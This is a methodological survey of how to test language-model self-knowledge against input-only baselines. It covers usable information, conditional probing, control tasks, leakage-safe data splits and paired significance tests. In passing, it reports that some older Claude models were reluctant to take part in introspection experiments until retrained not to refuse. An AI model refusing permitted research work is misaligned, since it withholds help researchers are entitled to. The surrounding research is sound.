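Accurate reports can't establish that a model understands its own states. Suppose a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passes some threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, and an input-only baseline couldn't match it, but nobody would say that the rule understands its own states.

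Lindsey has a similar requirement and says he didn't directly show that it was met. He argues indirectly that a model can't answer "yes" just by outputting the injected concept, so it must first have registered something about its state. But the threshold rule also registers something. Lindsey allows that a model may register only that a thought is unusual, so he and his critics disagree mainly about whether such a minimal signal counts as awareness.

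Looking inside the model could help to settle this. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did so for random preferences, using the open Qwen3 models. In the largest, with 32 billion parameters, the ability to choose came well before the ability to report:

| Point in training | Correlation of choices with target weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
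|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model was never trained to report its preferences. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but their reports didn't become accurate, and those of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices. So a model can learn to choose as Macbeth would without learning to describe his preferences.

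Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 small add-ons on top of each checkpoint, one for each of 32 new characters, and measured how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, which suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same stored information as the choices. However, all the accurate reporters came from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier, so the comparison is effectively between two checkpoints, and any other difference between them could explain the result.

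Another experiment gives more direct evidence that where a model stores its preferences affects how accurately it reports them. The 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences poorly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

These findings make it unlikely that accurate reports are a separate set of memorised claims that happens to match the choices, but they don't demonstrate second-order computation. A model could store a character's taste in washing machines and use it both to choose and to report, without representing that it is doing so.

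### Replication across many models

Training also affects what a model will report. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's experiments, and versions trained not to refuse did better. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection that had taken place, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers suppressed it. Counting a model's reports can therefore underestimate how much information it has.

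Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research in December and repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how models' denials that they have mental states affect the results. He calls the overall picture "fairly messy" and concludes that factors other than introspection can explain much of what looks like introspection.

That verdict partly depends on one's starting assumptions. Shiller doesn't assume that current training methods are likely to produce introspection, and someone who does could read the same mixed evidence more favourably. He also notes that outsiders can't test the most plausible candidates, because only the companies that own the leading models can alter their hidden states. He thinks it is now up to researchers with that access to show that their models differ from the open ones.

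## How strong the baseline should be and how to measure what lies beyond it

A hypothesis-only baseline is always limited because the premise contains information that the hypothesis lacks, but an input-only baseline for self-knowledge has no such fixed limit. A language model computes its hidden states from the prompt and its weights, so anyone who had both could recompute every hidden state. Even without the weights, a flexible enough classifier could learn the whole mapping from prompts to labels if it had unlimited training examples. In that sense, anything the model works out from the prompt is "recoverable from the input", although injected vectors and random sampling are exceptions because the prompt doesn't determine them. "Recoverable from the input" is therefore a useful description only if a researcher specifies which classifiers may attempt the recovery.

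Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a version of this for BERT. They used mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which is almost certainly true. Someone could then in principle work backwards from the hidden states to the sentence, so for a sentence *S* and any linguistic property *T*:

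*I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) = *I*(*T*; *S*)

The same reasoning applies to whether a model will answer a question correctly. The model's hidden states can't contain more information about this than the question does. When a probe on hidden states beats a text classifier, the information must be easier to extract from the hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues knew of only one possible attempt to define ease of extraction rigorously.

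### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, the messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decipher them. But a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them. The paper therefore measures information relative to a predictive family *V*, the set of predictors an observer may use, such as all logistic regressions.

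The uncertainty about a label *Y* that remains after the observer sees *X* is

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the minimum, over all predictors *f* in *V*, of the average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*)

Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label *y* after seeing *x*. In words, take the best predictor in the family and average its surprise at the true labels. Giving the true label a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and giving it a quarter costs 2 bits. Usable information is how far *X* lowers the uncertainty:

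*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Adding predictors to the family never increases the remaining uncertainty. If *X* and *Y* are independent, the usable information is zero for every family, so no baseline can predict a label that an experimenter draws at random.

Computation can also create usable information, though it can't create mutual information. Deciphering a message, for example, makes its contents readable without adding to them. A language model's layers may do something similar when they process a question. The name of a minor poet is an unfamiliar string to a classifier that counts words, but the model's hidden states may show plainly whether the model recognises it. Computation can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that hidden states may encode a label in a nonlinear form that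 simple predictors can't use, so a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

### Information beyond the prompt

Subtracting a baseline's score, as Seo and colleagues did with their probes, is an unreliable way to measure what a self-report adds. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that subtraction can miss information the baseline lacks. For example, hidden states might encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so these hidden states alone would predict parts of speech worse than a list giving each word's usual part of speech, and subtraction would give a negative result even though the hidden states contain exactly the information missing from the list.

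Hewitt and colleagues instead train one classifier on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden states together. The improvement is the conditional usable information. For a self-report *R*, a prompt *B* and a label *Y*, it is

*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *R*)

Suppose a model gets half of its questions right, so the right-or-wrong label has 1 bit of uncertainty. A classifier that reads the prompt leaves 0.80 bits, the self-report alone also leaves 0.80, and the two together leave 0.72. The report therefore provides 0.20 bits by itself but adds only 0.08 to the prompt classifier. Subtracting one score from the other would give zero and miss that added information. A witness who is right two times in three provides about 0.08 bits about a fair coin toss.

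The same calculation settles the tie in the invented quiz, where the topic classifier and the model both scored 75%:

| Case | Left by the prompt classifier (bits) | Left by the report | Left by both | Report's information beyond the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Quiz, forecasts follow the topic | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Quiz, forecasts right three times in four within each topic | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
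| Quiz, private signal right 70% of the time | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The last row shows the signal from the filtering example that was too weak to change any of the model's best yes-or-no forecasts. It doesn't improve accuracy, but it adds 0.09 bits because it shifts the probabilities.

For this reason, the model's report should go into the combined classifier as a degree of confidence where possible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered models' internal computations and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial, so the answers carried no information. Its stated confidence in those answers still separated altered trials from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647.

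The two classifiers should also be of the same kind and size, or the larger one may do better simply because it is larger. Hewitt and colleagues keep the designs identical by filling the empty half of the baseline's input with zeros. Conditioning made a difference when they tested ELMo, an older language model, for information about parts of speech beyond what a word's fixed vector supplies. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

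Conditioning doesn't make up for a weak baseline. If the prompt classifier only counts words, the report may add information that any well-read outsider could have supplied.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe trained on hidden states raises a different worry, which is that it may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer there. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, one of 45, and keeping it for every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. They define

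selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, they found:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real labels, and it can memorise almost anything. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that parts of speech are easy to read from the hidden states.

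Pimentel and colleagues reject this preference for simple probes. Any trained probe gives only an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so the best available probe gives the tightest estimate. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell sharply when the probes used hidden states from an untrained network, so the control score depends on both the hidden states and the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

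Both sides have a point, because a simple probe tests whether information is easy to read from the hidden states, while a powerful one tests whether it is there at all. An input-only baseline instead measures what an outsider could predict from the input. It should memorise every topic and phrase that helps, since an outsider could use those cues too.

Control tasks can't replace an input-only baseline either. A highly selective probe might still be decoding the topic of a question from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang's method also requires the same words to appear in training and testing, but most questions in a self-knowledge test appear only once. The nearest equivalent would assign each recurring topic a random label and check how easily the probe learns those labels.

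*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) offers a principle for deciding which probes count as simple. The paper proves that, under standard conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer hidden states that differ only by an affine transformation, such as a rotation, a stretch or a shift. The principle is that a probe family should give equivalent results in both models. If the family must also have a limited number of adjustable parameters, the only options are polynomials up to a fixed degree, with linear probes being degree 1. The principle doesn't determine the degree, which can matter a lot. On a test of agreement between tokens, a degree-2 probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 points of AUROC. The principle also applies only to probes on hidden states, so it doesn't determine how strong a text classifier should be.

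### From guessing to another language model

Researchers have used input-only baselines of very different strengths. Each tests some ordinary explanations for a model's good score, but a model that beats it may still have relied on the cues in the last column.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | One outcome is more common | Everything in the prompt |
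| Length and format | Long questions are harder, and yes-or-no questions are easier to guess | What the question is about |
| Word counts | Certain words go with right or wrong answers | Names and words absent from the training questions |
| Sentence embeddings from a small encoder | Topic and general meaning | Knowledge of the world, such as who is famous |
| Average layer-0 embeddings | Which words appear, including words similar to those in the training questions | Word order and context |
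| Large encoder trained on the labels | Wording, word order and a good deal of general knowledge | Difficulties that appear only when someone tries to answer |
| Another language model trained on the labels | General knowledge, attempts at the question and the first model's known habits | Whatever depends on the first model's weights and doesn't show in its record |

The baselines lower in the table are usually stronger, but not always. In Laubrock's test on chat messages, word counts did slightly better than layer-0 embeddings. For one of the models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested, question length predicted success better than the question's words did. So it is safer to run several baselines and compare the model with the best.

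The layer-0 baseline also isn't fully independent of the model under test, because a token's fixed vector may reflect how often that token appeared in the model's training data. If a model's self-knowledge consists partly of recognizing familiar names, this baseline could capture some of it. A tie with layer-0 embeddings is good evidence that the task doesn't need the model's later processing, but a tie with an unrelated encoder is better evidence that the task can be done without access to the model.

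Ferrara designed a test of whether models notice changes to their own computation. The altered model must beat the highest-scoring of three baselines: an unaltered copy of the model, a stronger open model, and a classifier trained on examples. In most of the design, the baselines receive the altered model's visible output as well as the prompt, so they also account for what a reader could infer from its answers. When the question comes before any output, they receive only the prompt and are therefore input-only baselines.

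Ferrara ran only the unaltered copy, the weakest of the three observers, which was enough because the result was negative. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, the models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, and no model beat even the unaltered copy. A positive result would have needed all three observers. In general, a claim of self-knowledge requires the model to beat the best baseline that a critic could reasonably propose. To challenge the claim, a skeptic needs only one fair baseline that ties with the model, and the challenge is especially strong if that baseline is crude.

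### Matching data and computation

A baseline can also be weak because it had too little to learn from. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict things like a particular word of their next answer, or which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Qwen3-235B showed the same advantage, although it predicted itself worse than the other models predicted themselves.

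The other models, however, had no examples of the target's behaviour. They could draw on general knowledge and their own habits, but couldn't learn that the target tends to open with a certain word or favour one side of a dilemma. The result shows that models differ and that their self-predictions partly reflect those differences. Binder and colleagues tested a stronger claim by giving the observer as many training questions about the target as the target had about itself.

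How much data the baseline should get depends on its purpose. Any amount is fair for showing that a label can be predicted from the text alone, so Singh and colleagues could give their classifiers far more examples than the models were given. To show that the model could have learned the cue from its examples, the baseline should get the same ones. The closest match is then a pretrained observer with those examples in its prompt, since a small classifier lacks the model's general knowledge.

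Strong classifiers also need more data before anyone can trust their scores. Xu and colleagues prove that, with *N* training examples, an estimate of usable information is off by no more than

4*R*ₙ + 2*B*√(2 ln(1/*δ*)/*N*)

with a probability of at least 1 − 2*δ*. *R*ₙ measures how well the predictive family can fit random labels, and *B* limits how extreme its log-probabilities can be. Both terms typically shrink with the square root of *N*, so halving the limit takes four times as much data. A large encoder trained on a few hundred questions may therefore do worse than word counts, which says little about what the text contains.

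Pimentel and colleagues found this problem even with large datasets. In six of eleven languages, their probes got no more information about parts of speech from BERT than from fixed word vectors. In Turkish, they got 0.13 bits less from BERT. Its hidden states can't contain less information than the words do, so the probes had failed to extract information that was there.

A researcher can check whether the baseline has had enough training data by training it on increasing amounts. If its score is still rising at the largest amount, the model's lead may disappear with more data. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, the baseline's score had levelled off. The baseline and the model also need equal computation. If the baseline can write out its reasoning but the model has to answer at once, the baseline has an advantage, and a tie is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it would be under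 equal conditions.

### Self-knowledge that overlaps with public cues

In the example with 0.80 bits, the report and the prompt classifier each provide 0.20 bits of information but only 0.28 together, so 0.12 bits overlap. The overlapping information in the report may come from the wording of the question or from an internal trace of how readily the model retrieved the answer. Questions about famous subjects are easy and produce strong traces, so the two sources often agree. The test can attribute only the report's remaining 0.08 bits to the model's internal state, although more of the report's information may come from there.

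A stronger baseline makes the overlap larger. Ashuach and colleagues found that Gemma's hidden states were the best outside predictor of other models' success in seven of nine comparisons on factual questions, and in all nine with nonlinear probes. This may be because Gemma represents question difficulty especially well, but its hidden states may also encode whether Gemma itself can answer the question, which is a good guide to whether the other models can. A model can therefore have real self-knowledge and still only tie with a baseline of this kind.

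Reporting several baselines helps show what a model's forecasts contain. If the forecasts beat word counts and sentence embeddings but add nothing to another language model's forecasts, they contain more than surface cues, but the rest could be general knowledge or a trace that both models share. A single comparison with the strongest baseline, the other language model, would not show that the forecasts contain more than surface cues.

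The overlap can even be negative. Suppose that in the quiz, the model reports only whether its result will be typical for the topic. Half of the typical results are right answers about geography and half are wrong answers about music, so the report alone doesn't help predict whether an answer is right. Combined with the topic, the report removes all remaining uncertainty. Only the conditional measure would detect this kind of self-knowledge.

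### Beating any outsider at the same cost

Song and colleagues, whose temperature experiment found no advantage for self-reports, limit how much computation an outside observer can use. They define introspection as a process that gives more reliable information about an AI's internal states than an observer without special knowledge could get with the same amount of computation or less. They measure computation rather than time, so slow hardware doesn't put the observer at a disadvantage. The process need not be perfectly reliable, and they would allow an amendment to exclude trivial states such as the value of a single neuron.

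Their reason is that self-reports would be valuable if they spared people the work of evaluating a model from outside, and they don't do that if an outsider can learn as much with no more effort. The definition also solves the problem of the unlimited classifier. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the predictive family contains everything an outsider could run with no more effort than the self-report takes.

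In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey finds this definition more compelling than Comșa and Shanahan's. He connects it to his rule that a detection counts only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the concept. Otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words, as any reader could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* adapts the definition but drops its condition about computation, requiring only that an observer who knows the input and output texts can't reliably recover the information. This works in the paper's experiment, where nothing in the text reveals the scoring rule. For ordinary questions, whether the information can be recovered would depend on how clever the observer is.

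It is difficult to decide what the outsider should be allowed to do. If the outsider may run the model, Binder's self-predictions fail the test, because giving the model the original prompt takes no more work than asking it for a prediction. Li and colleagues, in their study of verbalisers, also exclude anything that prompting the model would reveal. Singh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into GPT-4o, because an observer could sample the model's choices and estimate the weights. But this reasoning leaves out how many choices the observer would need. Plunkett and colleagues needed 50 choices per character to estimate five weights, while the model can report them in a few short answers. An outsider limited to as few answers would see too few choices to estimate the weights, so under that limit these reports probably pass.

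The definition also leaves open whether to count the compute used in training. A trained word-count classifier takes far less compute to run than a language model takes to reply, but training the classifier takes hundreds of labels, each of which requires a run of the model. If those runs count against the outsider, self-reports win many comparisons by default, though the enormous compute used to train the language model should then count as well. It seems fairer to ignore training on both sides when people will use a method many times, and to include it when they want a single answer. The phrase "without special knowledge" is also unclear, because a record of the model's past results could count as special knowledge. Singh and colleagues evidently think it doesn't, since they treat their trained classifiers' results as a case where self-reports fail the test.

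A more basic objection is that the definition makes introspection depend on what outsiders can do. People usually know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. If someone invented a cheap scanner that detected hunger more reliably, people's reports would stop being introspective by this definition, though nothing in their heads had changed. Comșa and Shanahan leave privileged access out of their definition, and note that some accounts of human introspection also give it less weight. The objection is sound if the definition is meant to describe what happens inside a model. But Song and colleagues defend the definition mainly as a way to decide whether asking the model is worthwhile, and the objection matters much less for that purpose.

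Even for that purpose, the definition has a flaw, because it sets the report against the outsider's method when the two could be combined. The students in Nelson's experiment would fail the test, since a question's difficulty for other people predicted their performance better than their own feeling of knowing did. Yet their feelings contained information that the difficulty ratings lacked. The report in the 0.80-bit example would also fail, because it only ties with the prompt classifier. A better test would start from the outsider's best method and compare using the same extra computation to ask the model with using it to improve the method. The report would pass if asking the model cut the uncertainty from 0.80 bits to 0.72 and no other use of that computation cut it as much.

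## Running and reporting the control

A researcher has to make most of the decisions behind a fair input-only baseline before training any classifier. The full procedure is:

1. State the claim and the observer it must beat. "The model knows what it knows" is too vague to test. "The model's forecasts are more accurate than those of any text classifier we can train on 5,000 of its past results" is specific enough.
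2. Fix the labels. Decide how to grade answers and how to count refusals, then check a sample of the grades by hand.
3. Split the questions into a training set and a test set. Keep related questions, narrow topics (such as one person or event) and templates on the same side.
4. Train several baselines using only the training set, and tune them as carefully as any probe.
5. Score the self-report and the baselines on the same test questions.
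6. Repeat the comparison on subject areas, or a whole dataset, that the training set doesn't cover.
7. Report both scores, the difference between them and a confidence interval for the difference.

### Margins, labels and tuning

Deciding in advance how far a probe must beat the baseline prevents researchers from choosing a flattering threshold afterwards. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, required a probe to beat the strongest baseline without hidden states by 0.05 AUROC, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. One of their classifiers, trained to tell apart two ways in which a model's reasoning can fail, led by 0.055 for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 0.049 for one with 4 billion. Only the first result met the margin, though the two are practically the same, so readers still need to see the size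 of each lead.

Bad labels are hard to catch later. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that grading answers by rules of thumb can give a probe an apparent signal that persists even in tests on new data, so step 6 can't make up for carelessness in step 2.

Researchers have less reason to tune the baseline than the self-report or probe, so poor tuning usually makes the self-report or probe look better by comparison. In another test, Subhnil and colleagues used classifiers to predict whether a model's answers were correct from eleven features of its written reasoning, such as how often it checked its own work. A flexible classifier scored 0.77 to 0.78, better than a logistic regression on the same features. The probe scored 0.81, so its lead over the flexible classifier was smaller than the margin. Its lead would have looked larger if the logistic regression had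 been the only baseline.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the tuning. Kirin's probe on logic puzzles beat a classifier that counted words by 0.118 AUROC (interval 0.032 to 0.206), but its lead over puzzle length and number of reasoning steps was only about 0.07.

Testing more probes than baselines can also give the probes an unfair advantage. Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four text baselines, and warns that this gives the probe a small lead even when the hidden states contain no extra information. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) avoided the problem by choosing the layer within the training set. Likewise, a researcher who tries 24 wordings of a self-report question should choose one on the training set, not report whichever did best on the test set.

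### Keeping related questions together

If similar questions appear in both training and test sets, a classifier can score well by memorizing them, and this leakage can help one method much more than another. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured this on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. When they split the questions at random, a small neural network trained on Llama's hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.904. When they kept each scientist's questions together, it scored only 0.73 or 0.77 (the paper gives both figures). Their own method, which removes key words from a question and measures how the model's preference between answers shifts, scored 0.917 with the random split and 0.908 with the grouped one.

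Leakage between the training and test sets may help both a probe and a text baseline, because both learn from the training set. Kazei didn't group questions by template, and argues that this helped the text baselines at least as much as the probes. But if a model reports on itself without any training, leakage helps only the baseline. A leaky split could therefore let the baseline tie with a model that has real self-knowledge, so researchers who use a tie as evidence against self-knowledge also need to split their data carefully.

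Matched pairs need particular care, because the two items in a pair are nearly identical but have opposite labels. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a random split often put one item in the training set and its partner in the test set. The probe tended to give the test item its partner's label, and its accuracy was 24%, far below chance. Its accuracy was 56% when both items in each pair were kept in the same set.

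Splitting pairs between the training and test sets can also inflate a score. The first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reported that a probe predicted which of two replies people preferred with 84.5% accuracy. The data contained each pair twice, once in each order, and the probe was built so that reversing the order reversed its answer. Learning the answer for one copy therefore also gave it the answer for the other. After the pairs were kept together and another error was fixed, accuracy was about 60%. The paper recommends splitting by the unit that generated the data, then checking that no unit appears in both sets.

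Leakage doesn't always matter. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all versions of a problem together when splitting the data changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 for any of five models. But the check is easy, so there is little reason to skip it.

Tests on new subject areas are harder to interpret, because a probe can fail there as easily as a baseline. Mendi and Bent trained probes on three-line extracts from conversations that did little better than chance on full conversations. A probe's success on new material is more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording to test whether hidden states reveal what a request requires of a model. Probes were right about the misleading aspect 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text baselines. But if a self-report's lead grows on new topics, the baseline may have got worse,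 as it did when Seo and colleagues separated the topics in ParaRel.

### One lead, two conclusions

Suppose a model's self-report is right on 780 of 1,000 test questions and the best baseline is right on 740. Whether this lead of four percentage points is convincing depends on how often the two disagree, which can't be determined from the accuracies alone.

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
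|---|---|---|
| Both right | 690 | 540 |
| Only the self-report right | 90 | 240 |
| Only the baseline right | 50 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 170 | 20 |
| McNemar's statistic | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| *p*-value | 0.0007 | 0.057 |
| Lead, with 95% interval | 4.0 points (1.7 to 6.3) | 4.0 points (−0.1 to 8.1) |

McNemar's test is designed for two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same items. If *b* is the number of items that only the self-report gets right and *c* the number that only the baseline gets right, the statistic is

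χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

The test ignores questions that the model and the baseline both get right or both get wrong, because they don't show which is more accurate. If the two are equally accurate, each remaining question is like a coin toss. In 140 tosses, we would expect about 70 heads, give or take 6, so 90 would be very surprising. In 440 tosses, we would expect about 220, give or take 10, so 240 would be less surprising. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two are equally accurate. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the 90–50 split is significant.

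The evidence that the self-report is more accurate than the baseline is weaker in the second case than in the first, but the evidence that it contains information the baseline lacks is stronger. McNemar's test compares the accuracy of the two predictors, while the conditional measure from the previous section measures what the report adds to the baseline. In the second case, the two agree on 560 questions and are right on 540 of them (96%), so anyone who had both would know when to trust them. In the first case, they are right on only 80% of the questions where they agree. If the counts divide evenly between questions the model answered correctly and questions it missed, the report adds about 0.08 bits to the baseline's forecast in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

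Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test on samples of up to 100 pairs. They recommend against the exact version and the one with a continuity correction, because both miss too many real differences, and prefer a version called mid-*p*. In a medical study of 21 children, the formula above gives a *p*-value of 0.034, mid-*p* gives 0.039 and the exact version gives 0.070. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity correction, and Mendi and Bent use the exact test for some of their experiments. With 1,000 items, the choice of version would not change either verdict in the table. With few items, an overly cautious version makes a tie more likely, which favours sceptics of self-knowledge.

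All these versions assume the questions are independent, but questions about the same topic often aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons, with wider error bars when questions come in related groups. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 200 topics with five questions each, and the self-report's lead is correlated within topics at 0.2. The variance is then 1.8 times as large, and the first interval widens from 1.7–6.3 points to 0.9–7.1 points.

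AUROC has no right-or-wrong result for each item, so a researcher can use a bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from the test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference each time. Subhnil and colleagues drew whole problems instead of single attempts, which keeps related results together. The software library *evalci* (2026) can do the same and estimate how many items a test needs. A researcher would need roughly 700 questions with the first pattern of disagreements, and 2,200 with the second, to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point lead. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas for confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items.

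Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found that rankings of six models on 1,497 questions were trustworthy only after pairing results by question and accounting for the number of comparisons. A researcher who tests ten models and reports the one that beat its baseline needs a stricter significance threshold. A claim that one model beats all five of its baselines doesn't need a stricter threshold, because the model has to pass every test.

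The simplest safeguard is to publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate the rest. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports these counts when comparing two models, along with the *p*-value and an interval for the difference.

### What each result supports

| Result | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
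| Baseline equal | "A classifier that sees only the prompt is as accurate, so this score isn't evidence of privileged access." | "The model has no self-knowledge." |
| Baseline lower | "The reports are more accurate than our baselines could be from the prompt." | "The information isn't in the prompt." |
| Baseline at chance by design | "The reports contain information that the prompt can't supply." | "The model understands its own states." |
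| Baseline higher | "A text classifier predicts the model better than the model predicts itself." | "The model knows nothing about itself that the classifier doesn't." |

A non-significant difference doesn't show that the baseline is equal to the self-report. In the second column of the invented example, the self-report could plausibly be eight points better. An equivalence test shows how large a lead the data can rule out. Suppose the self-report were right on 780 questions and the baseline on 775, including 45 that only the self-report got right and 40 that only the baseline got right. Any real lead would then probably be under about two points, which would be a tie for most purposes. Ferrara used this method to show that any ability of the tested models to report changes to their computation raised AUROC by less than 0.15 percentage points, averaged over all the trials.

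Small studies can rarely rule out a substantial advantage from private information. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), a probe on one model's hidden states predicted which image conditions would give that model trouble slightly better than probes on two other models did. The lead was 0.09 on a correlation scale, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.28. The paper rightly concludes only that it found no private information, because the interval includes leads as high as 0.28, which would be substantial.

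A null result may also come from a broken experiment. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a probe that scored at chance while the software was inserting the start-of-text marker twice, and fixing this changed the score. To guard against such errors, Ferrara trained a model to report the changes and gave it the same test, which it passed almost perfectly.

A baseline that scores lower than the probe may have missed information that is in the text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead concludes that the information is missing from the text. It compared a probe on the model's first step of reasoning with a classifier that used the word counts of that step, and the probe led by 0.197 AUROC. The lead is large, but it shows only that the word counts didn't capture the information, and a competent reader might have noticed the same mistakes.

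An input-only baseline can score at chance either because the prompt contains no useful cues or because the baseline is too weak to find them. Only the first explanation supports the wording in the table. It applies to the injections in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, because they leave the text unchanged. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* used a more limited design, in which an ant walks around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions were the right answers to other questions, and a classifier that saw only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500. This rules out cues in the position alone, but a reader who also saw the ant's moves could work out the answer.

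Even if the baseline scores higher than the self-report, the two together may score higher than the baseline alone, as in the experiment by Nelson and colleagues, so a researcher should also test the combination.

### How common the control is

The control isn't yet standard, but it has become much more common. Between May and November 2026, at least seven papers compared probes on language models with classifiers that read text. Kazei sets the strictest standard, counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats the strongest text baseline by more than the variation between test runs.

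Mendi and Bent show why such a rule is useful. They studied when Qwen3-8B decides whether to interrupt a group conversation. A probe on its hidden states before it started reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, which might have suggested that the model had already begun to decide. But a classifier that counted the words in the conversation scored 0.631. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 and the text classifier 0.621, so the decision was present in the hidden states before that model answered. For the original model, the probe's score rose to 0.976 after the reasoning. But the text classifier wasn't given that reasoning, so the probe may only have picked up a decision already written there.

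These papers mostly test probes, not self-reports, and several of their baselines read the model's output as well as the prompt. They also don't show what share of researchers use the control. Kazei calls it rare in work on predicting correctness. In research on introspection, *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) describes a recurring concern that outside observers could explain the results, but researchers can recognise this concern without testing for it. The checks that *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends for self-reports include altering the model's internals and rephrasing the question. Both are useful, but neither would show whether someone reading the prompt could do as well.

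According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test. Without one, readers can't tell whether a small lead over an input-only baseline is just noise.

In an August 2026 count, one reader retrieved 101 posts under the "introspection" tag on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Of these, 22 were about language models, and none of their experiments compared the model with an outside observer. This is a very narrow sample, since it covers one tag on one forum and depends on one person's judgement of which posts to include. It also misses papers that did use observers, such as those by Binder and colleagues and by Song and colleagues. Most of the experiments were versions of concept injection, which doesn't need this control. A random sample of papers in which the prompt could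 give away the answer would give a better estimate of how often researchers use the control.
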